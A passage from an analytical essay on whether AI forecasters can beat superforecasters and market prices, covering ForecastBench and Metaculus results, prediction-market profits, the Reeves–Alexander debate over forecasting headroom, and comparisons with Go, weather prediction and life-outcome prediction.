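In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous analyst Dominus (2026) compared 527 ForecastBench entries with the market price on the day the forecasts were due. 442 entries were significantly less accurate than that price. After correcting for the number of tests, none was clearly more accurate. The test was demanding because the market price included in each question was ten days older than the one Dominus used.

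Most of the models' skill on these questions came from the price. ForecastBench converts Brier scores to a scale where always answering 50% scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. According to Dominus, the institute's own test models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. They would have scored 70.9 if they had submitted the price they saw.

Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest to beating the market. On the 57 platform questions with known answers, the superforecasters had an average Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market price. Their leads over the price are each statistically significant when tested separately. This is some evidence that the best forecasters, human and artificial, have information that these prices don't reflect. But some of the platforms don't use real money, and their prices should be easier to beat than share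 prices.

According to Good Judgment, the *Financial Times* tested an AI system on forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions from November 2024 on, with controls to keep later information out. The system only matched the market, and its written reasoning showed that it relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment says that superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. In September 2025 they were certain of a cut, while market prices implied a chance in the low 90s. At 92 cents, a contract paying $1 if the Fed cut rates would have earned almost 9%.

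### The Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to anyone and has about fifty questions a season. In spring 2026, people took the first two places and an AI from the forecasting company Preseen came third. The summer Cup ended on September 5 with AIs in first, second and fifth place, according to Hindustan Times. It was the first Cup that an AI had won. Metaculus users had given that result a 15% chance during the contest.

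Jeffrey Liang, working alone, built the winning bot in under 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars and beat four startups that had together raised more than $15 million. His win suggests that much of the skill comes from language models that anyone can rent. Astral Codex Ten puts ordinary models such as ChatGPT and Claude only about six months behind the specialized forecasting systems. A trader whose advantage came from a bot like Liang's would soon have competitors with the same tools.

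The Cup is weaker evidence than the matches against the Pros. Its human entrants are not necessarily the best in the world, and with only fifty questions, luck has a large effect on the rankings. Only two of the people who finished in the top ten in the spring were in the top ten partway through the summer. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, published in Telling the Future by a writer who works with Preseen, compares Cup placings to exhibition results. The human entrants also had help, since many of the best human forecasters now use AI for research. The Metaculus Cup for fall 2026 runs until January 1, 2027.

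### Money won on prediction markets

On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. Theo Summer, a co-founder of Preseen, used AI tools to turn $35 into about $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, one of the largest US prediction markets. The Straits Times names him in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, and Hindustan Times ranks the return sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

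The developer's money grew about 55,000-fold, and another seven months at that rate would have brought him over $100 billion. He told Alexander that he couldn't do it again, because Kalshi has a limited amount of easy money and his AI had already taken it. People with similar AIs were also starting to compete for what was left.

Turning $35 into $1.94 million doesn't prove skill, because luck could also explain it. Someone who makes only fair bets has at most one chance in 55,000 of doing this, but millions of people use prediction markets. If a million of them had each tried it, up to 18 could have been expected to succeed. The record would prove skill if it consisted of hundreds of small wins on unrelated questions rather than a few enormous bets.

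FutureSearch, which came fifth in the Cup, has a more modest record. Its AI had made 6% since June on a Kalshi portfolio that started at $100,000. That would be about 26% a year if it continued, but the profit is only $6,000 from one summer.

A founder of FutureSearch also told Alexander at a conference that his AI was 25% ahead of the stock market with a market-neutral portfolio. Such a portfolio balances bets on rising shares with bets on falling ones so that its return doesn't depend on how the whole market moves. Alexander believed him but said the result could be luck. The claim rests on the founder's word, without an audit, and founders whose AIs had lost money would have had little reason to mention it.

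If the portfolio's yearly return has a standard deviation of 20%, even a true lead of 25 percentage points a year would take about two and a half years before it had a 50% chance of being distinguishable from luck.

These profits, like those of the earnings thieves, are very high returns on small accounts. Alexander says that a successful human trader may spend hours finding and studying a mispriced contract, then invest only a few thousand dollars before the price corrects. An AI can do this for hundreds of contracts a week. Most of its gains come from doing more work than people can, not from understanding the world better than the best of them. One of Preseen's founders told The Straits Times that he expects AI systems to dominate these markets soon and leave little for small investors.

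### Reeves's case that little headroom is left

The argument over how much room forecasts have to improve goes back to *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), by Sharad Goel, Daniel Reeves, Duncan Watts and David Pennock. They compared prediction markets with polls and very simple statistical models on American football, baseball and film revenues. The markets' typical error was only about 3% smaller for sports and 6% smaller for films.

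Reeves renewed the case in July 2026, arguing in AGI Friday's *Contra Scott Alexander on AI Superforecasting* that most things people want to predict are chaotic. For example, a game between two good teams is close to a coin flip. Accounting for home advantage improves the forecast a little, and studying the players adds a tiny bit more, but nobody can improve it much further. He therefore expects AI to become only slightly better than the best human forecasters.

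Reeves expects AI to become vastly better than people at most things, but thinks Narayanan and Kapoor chose a bad test in forecasting because it leaves so little room for improvement. In a footnote, he limits his claim to the next couple of years and allows that "maybe all bets are off for an actual superintelligence." Optimists who cite him for the claim that a vastly superior predictor would gain little go beyond what he defends.

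### Alexander's reply

Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* that 3% looks small only because almost every improvement in sports forecasting is small. In the 2010 study, a model based on each football team's record had a typical error 0.8 points smaller than one based only on which team was at home. The market's typical error was another 0.4 points smaller, half the improvement that came from using the teams' records.

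Sports are also unusually hard to predict because leagues use salary caps and player drafts to keep teams evenly matched. To address this, Goel and his colleagues repeated their comparison on the 37% of football games in which a team with a winning record played one with a losing record, and found that the market's lead was still small. The typical error was 15.1 points for the model that used only home advantage, 13.5 for the model with team records, and 13.0 for the best market.

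Alexander wasn't convinced, because geopolitical questions are more predictable than games. In the sports data, the markets' Brier score was only 0.04 better than the score for always answering 50%, while the Pros on Metaculus beat that baseline by 0.13.

This shows that nobody should apply the sports figure to geopolitics, but not that anyone could do better than the Pros. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the Pros' average score must be about 0.12. Any forecaster could improve on that by at most 0.12, and nobody knows how much of that error is irreducible. If geopolitical questions are easier, people could be closer to the limit on them than on sports.

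Reeves's evidence has a similar gap, because the 2010 study measured how much more accurate the market was than a simple model, not how close it was to perfect. Since the market was only slightly more accurate despite all the effort behind it, Reeves infers that little is left to find. But the market and the model may have had similar errors because they relied on the same obvious facts. As with fund managers' records, a small difference between two human-level methods doesn't show how well a much better one would do.

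How much greater understanding improves a forecast probably depends on the subject. Alexander gives the example of whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050. Someone who understood AI and economics far better than anyone alive might be able to answer that almost with certainty, but no amount of understanding would make the result of a football game that predictable. For an investor, whether a new type of battery will work is more like the jobs question, while whether a storm will close a port in March is more like the football game.

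### How far above people a forecaster might go

Alexander put the chance that AIs will end up forecasting far better than the best people at about 70%. To estimate how much better, he used a scale on which an average person scores 0, professional superforecasters 35, the best human team 40 to 50, and a perfect forecaster about 100. He then made three guesses about the highest score an AI could reach, each based on a different comparison, and converted each into the probability the AI would give for a contract that the market prices at 50%.

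| How far AI could go beyond the best people | Highest score | AI's average forecast when the event does happen |
|---|---|---|
| As far as markets went beyond simple models | 56 | 54% |
| As far as the best human team went beyond ordinary superforecasters | 65 | 56% |
| As far as the best chess programs are beyond champions | 85 | 62% |

These are analogies, not measurements, and Alexander says the arithmetic is rough and AI supplied some of it. Neither chess nor the history of prediction markets determines how predictable elections are. The table is useful mainly for showing what improvements of this size would be worth.

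### What a small improvement is worth to a trader

An average forecast of 54% for events that happen sounds like a four-point advantage over a price of 50%, but it implies a much larger one. Suppose the AI takes contracts priced at 50 cents and says 64% for half of them and 36% for the other half, and that its probabilities are right. Of the events that then happen, 64% are ones it rated at 64%, and the rest are ones it rated at 36%. Its average forecast for those events is

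0.64 × 64% + 0.36 × 36% ≈ 54%

So an AI at the most cautious level in the table would typically be right to disagree with the price by 14 points. It could pay 50 cents for a contract worth 64 cents on average, an expected profit of 28% per bet before fees. By the same reasoning, the table's 56% corresponds to disagreements of about 17 points, and its 62% to about 24.

If the AI sized its stakes by the logarithmic rule, its money would grow by about 4% per bet, or roughly 50-fold over 100 consecutive bets. This assumes that its orders never move the price, which is possible for a $35 account but not for a $2 million account on Kalshi. That is why Summer could earn his return but couldn't repeat it.

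The same calculation works for the percentages that Reeves uses. On contracts priced at 50 cents, a forecaster whose typical error is 3% smaller than the market's must disagree with the price by about 12 points. Reeves calls the difference between markets and simple models "razor thin", and it is for someone who just wants to know who will win. But a trader with a 3% lead over the market would expect to earn 24% on each bet.

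The point also applies to shares. If a forecast removes 3% of the typical error left in a price, its correlation with the remaining gap between price and value is about 0.24. In Kyle's single-round model, a lone trader with that forecast earns 24% of what she would earn with perfect foresight. A 6% reduction in error would raise that figure to 34%.

A predictor can therefore make substantial profits even if Reeves is right that irreducible error is high and forecasts can improve by only a few percent.

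In the 2010 study, the market had a smaller error than the simple model of football games, so someone who bet on the model's forecasts would have been the less informed trader. These results therefore don't show that the model would have made money.

### What a tie with the best humans can show

We would see parity if people and machines had both reached the limit of prediction, but also if machines were passing people on their way to something much better. Between the spring and summer matches, the bots gained one point against the Pros, with an uncertainty range from a loss of about 6 points to a gain of about 8. Metaculus estimates that the leading standard models improve by roughly 0.9 points a month, which would have added 3 or 4 points between the two seasons. The results are consistent with both that trend and a plateau.

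The matches contain some evidence that neither team was at the limit of accuracy. Two forecasters who make the best possible use of the same facts must give the same probability, so if they disagree, at least one of them could do better. If each has facts the other lacks, someone with both sets of facts could do better than either.

The teams' forecasts differed. The Pros did better on 64% of the spring questions, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. The interval for the spring result implies that the teams' scores typically differed by about 18 points on a single question. On an evenly balanced yes-or-no question, that is roughly the difference between forecasting 50% and 60%.

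When two forecasters are equally accurate, the average of their forecasts always has a better Brier score than either, by a quarter of the squared difference between their forecasts. For a typical difference of ten percentage points, the improvement is 0.0025. This is small compared with the Pros' score of 0.12, and the estimate assumes that the teams differed as much on ordinary yes-or-no questions as they did overall. But in a market where prices were as accurate as either team's forecasts, someone who used the average would typically disagree with the price by five points. On a 50-cent contract, that is an expected profit of 10% before fees.

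AI forecasters also have faults that are probably fixable. Telling the Future reports that these forecasters can't open some web pages that people read easily, and sometimes misapply probability or rely too much on their own reasoning. Metaculus describes a bot that lost 80 points on one question because of a units error. If bots can tie with professionals despite such faults, they should do somewhat better once the faults are fixed.

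These are reasons to expect machines to pass the best people, but not to expect them to go far beyond. A lead that kept growing would be strong evidence that people had never been near the limit of predictability. A long plateau would be harder to interpret, because today's bots are trained mostly on human writing, use the same news as their opponents and are often given prices that people have set. They could therefore stay at the human level even if events were much more predictable.

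More matches should reveal a large lead fairly soon. On evenly balanced questions, an AI at the most cautious level in Alexander's table would score about 4 points higher on Metaculus's scale than forecasters who were only as good as the market. If the questions were as noisy as those in the spring match, about 80 would give an even chance of detecting that lead, so one season could be enough. The same chance of detecting a one-point lead would take about 1,300 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute has planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026, which would replace the forecasts from 2024.

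## Fields where machines were measured against the best people

Machines have only just matched the best people in forecasting contests, so nobody knows yet how far ahead they will get. Other fields have longer records, which can help test the claim behind the pessimist reply, that fierce competition among people does not show how much better anyone could do. Go clearly supports that claim. Weather forecasting has had room to improve, but progress is slow and theory suggests a limit. In predicting how people's lives turn out, nobody has found much room for improvement.

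### Go and the handicap against God

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a board with 361 points, and whoever surrounds more territory wins. A weaker player can start with extra stones, and the number she needs for an even game measures the gap in skill. Professionals used to ask how many stones they would need against the God of Go, a hypothetical player who never makes a mistake.

The usual estimate was that a top Go professional would need a two-stone handicap to play evenly against God, meaning a perfect player. Go Seigen, one of the great players of the twentieth century, and Lee Sedol, the leading player of the 2000s, both gave this estimate, according to Go Magic's *Chapter 1*. A forum post by BobMyers (2005), in *Statistical measures of ideal pro strength*, quotes a Go book with some higher estimates. Most of the book's estimates put God three ranks above top professionals,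 and one professional would not bet his life on a game with fewer than four stones. Two stones are worth about 18 points, or 5% of the board, so by the usual estimate the best people had little left to learn.

For decades, Go programs were much weaker than professional players, who in 1998 could still beat programs that started with 25 extra stones. In March 2016 Lee Sedol played five games against AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind. He had judged from its earlier games that it was at least two stones weaker than he was, and he thought the only question was whether he would lose even one game, but he lost four.

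Programs were soon giving handicaps to professional Go players. In January 2018, Tencent's program Fine Art gave them two stones, the handicap they had thought would be enough against God, and won 30 of 34 games. Ke Jie, then one of the strongest players in the world, lost in 77 moves (International Go Federation's *Two stones! Fine Art defeated Ke Jie 9P after giving two stones*).

People have since done better. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, played the program KataGo with a two-stone handicap and won two games out of three, although some analysts had thought he might need six stones (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Shin chose two stones because he expected three to give him the advantage (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo in series opener*). With only the 12% chance per game that professionals had against Fine Art, he would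 have won such a match about 4% of the time.

The match conditions helped Shin. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and could not compute during Shin's turns, while Shin had five hours, according to a report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). Before the match, he had never beaten a similarly strong program in practice, even with a two-stone head start (International Business Times Australia's *Go World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Shocks AI KataGo With 4.5-Point Win*). Afterwards he said he still wasn't confident of winning consistently.

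So the old guess of two or three stones was about right for the gap to today's best programs under these conditions. But no program plays perfectly, so the gap to a perfect player must be larger. People have also improved since they made the guess. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023) used a program to judge 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. Their moves became significantly better after superhuman programs appeared, and they played previously unseen moves more often. A professional who commentated on Shin's match thought that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones.

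This strongly supports the pessimists. Despite competing with one another, professionals had missed better moves, and people learned to play some of them within a few years of seeing a machine do it.

A small lead can also be decisive in Go. With an advantage of 5% of the board, AI is strong enough that people "simply cannot beat AI in an even game," according to Shin. In trading, being slightly better than the next trader doesn't win all the profit, because a trader's profit depends on the size of the errors she finds.

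### Weather and the two-week limit

Peter Bauer, Alan Thorpe and Gilbert Brunet estimated in a 2015 review, *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, that forecasts three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of range per decade. By 2019 a five-day forecast was about as accurate as a one-day forecast in 1980. The best forecasts in 1980 were therefore at least four days short of the limit at that level of accuracy.

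Those gains came from faster computers, satellites and better physical models, which calculate how the air will move. Since 2023, AI models have learned to forecast by training on about 40 years of past weather. Google DeepMind's GraphCast beat the leading European physical model on about 90% of 1,380 measures and took less than a minute to produce a ten-day forecast. In 2024 its successor GenCast, which estimates the chances of different outcomes up to 15 days ahead, beat the European equivalent on 97% of measures. The margins were often modest, with errors roughly a tenth smaller. The later paper *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* reports an exception. A model that learns from past weather has few examples of such extremes to learn from.

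In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz argued on theoretical grounds that nobody could forecast day-to-day weather much beyond two weeks. He saw that errors in small patterns, such as single clouds, grow much faster than errors in large ones. If all errors doubled at the same rate, each doubling of precision would add the same amount of time to a forecast, and there would be no final limit.

Suppose an error takes five days to spread from patterns half the size of a large storm system to the whole system. Suppose also that each halving of size cuts the time to 63%, the ratio that a standard theory of turbulence implies. Measuring ever finer detail then extends the forecast by less and less:

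5 + 3.1 + 2.0 + 1.25 + … ≈ 13.5 days

Even perfect measurements down to the smallest gust could not extend it beyond that total.

Weather forecasts have not reached the limit of predictability. In *What is the predictability limit of midlatitude weather?* (2019), Fuqing Zhang and colleagues estimated that forecasts were useful to about ten days and that starting measurements ten times as accurate would extend that by up to five days. Most of the remaining possible improvement therefore depends on better instruments, which intelligence alone can't replace.

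*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (2025) questions the two-week limit on weather forecasting. The researchers adjusted the starting conditions of GraphCast's forecasts for 2020 so that the forecasts matched the weather that followed as closely as possible. The adjusted forecasts had 86% less error at ten days and remained useful for more than 30 days.

Nobody could have made those forecasts in 2020, because the adjustments used weather that had not happened yet. Some of the adjustments probably also made up for faults in GraphCast. When the researchers gave the adjusted starting conditions to a different AI model, its error fell by at most 21%.

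Another reason for doubt is that Tobias Selz and George Craig found in 2023 that an AI weather model failed to reproduce the rapid early growth of tiny errors, so it would wrongly suggest that weather has no limit of predictability. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) examines whether this is a fault or an advantage in an accurate forecasting model. For now, the 30-day result shows only that a month of weather can be consistent with a model's starting point, not that anyone could measure that starting point in time.

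### Predicting how lives turn out

Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues ran the Fragile Families Challenge, a prediction contest described in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020). It used a study that had followed 4,242 families from a child's birth and recorded 12,942 facts about each by the time the child was nine. Teams saw six outcomes at age 15 for half of the families and had to predict them for the rest. The outcomes included the child's school grades, whether the family had been evicted and whether a parent had lost a job.

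The organizers received valid entries from 160 teams, many of which used machine learning. The best entries explained about 20% of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about 5% in the other four outcomes. A simple model with four variables did almost as well as the best entries and beat many of the others. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, plus the outcome, or a close proxy for it, at age nine.

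The teams' predictions were closer to one another than to the truth, and combining them hardly helped. We would expect this if all the teams had reached the limit of what could be predicted from the data, but teams with the same data and similar training could also have overlooked the same things. Narayanan, who later predicted that irreducible error would keep AI from far outperforming people at forecasting elections, was one of the study's many co-authors.

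Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families to find out what the predictions had missed (*The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, 2024). They split the prediction error into an irreducible part and a penalty for the forecaster's own mistakes, as in the formula for the expected Brier score. A forecaster can't reduce the first part using only the facts the survey recorded, but could reduce it by collecting other facts.

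One boy, whom the researchers call Charles, had a grade average of 1.75 when the best model predicted 3.15. He attended an online school from home, and that term he had moved from the dining room to the basement, where he played video games. No survey at age nine could have recorded this. A girl called Lola did better than predicted, perhaps because an elderly neighbor had got her ready for school every morning when her home life was unstable. A survey could have included a question about that, but the researchers found no short list of extra questions that would have greatly improved the predictions.

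The second part, learning error, comes from having too few examples. The teams had 2,121 children with known grades to learn from. Even if an expert cut the list to 1,000 facts, a model that included only their separate and pairwise effects would have to estimate 500,500 numbers. Adding more children would reduce only the learning error, while adding more facts about each child would reduce the irreducible error but make learning harder.

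Martin and Nagel's investors had the same difficulty with company characteristics, and in both cases the solution is to know beforehand which facts matter. Lundberg and colleagues saw no evidence that anyone has such knowledge about people's lives, and thought it unclear whether anyone ever would. Pessimists can answer that a mind far above human level might have it. The Challenge didn't test such a mind, so its results can't show whether they are right.

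Later attempts have mostly failed too. *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds of Life Outcomes* (2026) reports poor predictions from thousands of models for each outcome. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with records that cover a whole population. *Large language models predict cognition and education close to or better than genomics or expert assessment* reports a more encouraging result, using essays by people born in Britain in 1958. Language models made predictions from text that older methods could hardly have used, as GPT-4 did with headlines.

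Even improvements as small as those in the Challenge could be valuable to a trader. A model that explains 20% of the variation has a typical error only about 3% smaller than one that explains 15%, but a 3% lead over the price was enough to produce large profits in the examples based on Reeves's figures.

### Features that predict headroom

These fields suggest several reasons why a better mind helps more in some places than in others. The table compares them with markets.

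| Feature | Go | Weather | Life outcomes | Markets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete information | Yes | No, but instruments observe much of it | No | No, companies keep many facts private |
| Practice against oneself | Unlimited | Simulations based on physics | None | Simulations based on guesses about investors |
| Growth of small errors | Players can respond after every move | Fast | Large over several years | Limited over hours, large over years |
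| Missing data | None that practice cannot supply | Few examples of extremes | Too few people, too many possible causes | Many examples of short-range moves, few of long-range ones |
| Response to forecasts | The opponent responds, under fixed rules | None | Usually small | Strong |

Go is well suited to machine learning because the whole position is visible on the board, and a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from results that the rules determine exactly. A trading program can also practice against copies of itself, but it learns to beat real investors only if they behave like those copies.

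Some market problems do resemble Go. Anyone could calculate from published prices that the British bond Electricity 3% was a worse investment than a mixture of other bonds. Working out what a reworded annual report means also depends partly on reasoning about the text. Greater intelligence alone should help most with problems like these. Predicting next year's profits is more like predicting Charles's grades, because much of the answer depends on events that have not happened yet or that nobody outside the company can see.

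How far ahead the trader looks also matters. Over short periods, a better learner has more past examples to learn from, and small errors have less time to grow.

The main difference between markets and weather is that markets respond to forecasts. Predicting rain doesn't change whether it falls, so a forecaster who learns to predict a day further ahead keeps that ability. A trader could use the extra day to bet on natural gas, but her orders would move the price, and the profit would disappear once rival traders had equally good forecasts.

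Rivals also change the data a machine learns from. Suppose a careless investor's sales would push a share down 1% over a day. If another trader notices and buys when the share has fallen 0.5%, the 1% fall never appears in the price history. Capital Gains points out that anyone who wanted to solve the market completely would have to work out what prices would have done if a thousand other traders had not already solved parts of it.

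Such a trader would also have to predict how her rivals behave when their strategies fail. In 2007, many funds that traded by computer had spread borrowed money over the same set of strategies. When some funds had to sell, their sales caused losses for the others, which then had to sell too. Strategies that had looked like separate bets in past data lost money together. Weather models can also all be wrong at once, but their errors don't make the storm worse.

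### How far the comparison goes

Go refutes the general rule that the best people must be near the limit of possible performance wherever they compete hard. It can't show that markets have similar room for improvement, and an advantage measured in Go stones or days of weather forecasting can't be converted into dollars of trading profit.

The examples are also a biased sample, because we can measure how far machines exceed people only in fields where they already do. Machines got there first in games, where they have complete information and unlimited practice, so the best-known cases of large headroom come from fields unlike markets. The sample can also make headroom look too small, because a field where every attempt has failed, such as predicting life outcomes, may be close to its limit or may only lack a better method, as Go did in 2015.

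Weather forecasting is probably the most useful comparison for the prediction claim, because forecasters improved a great deal over decades but still faced a limit that better reasoning could not remove. It is much less useful for the profit claim, because meteorologists do not have to outbid one another to benefit from a correct forecast.
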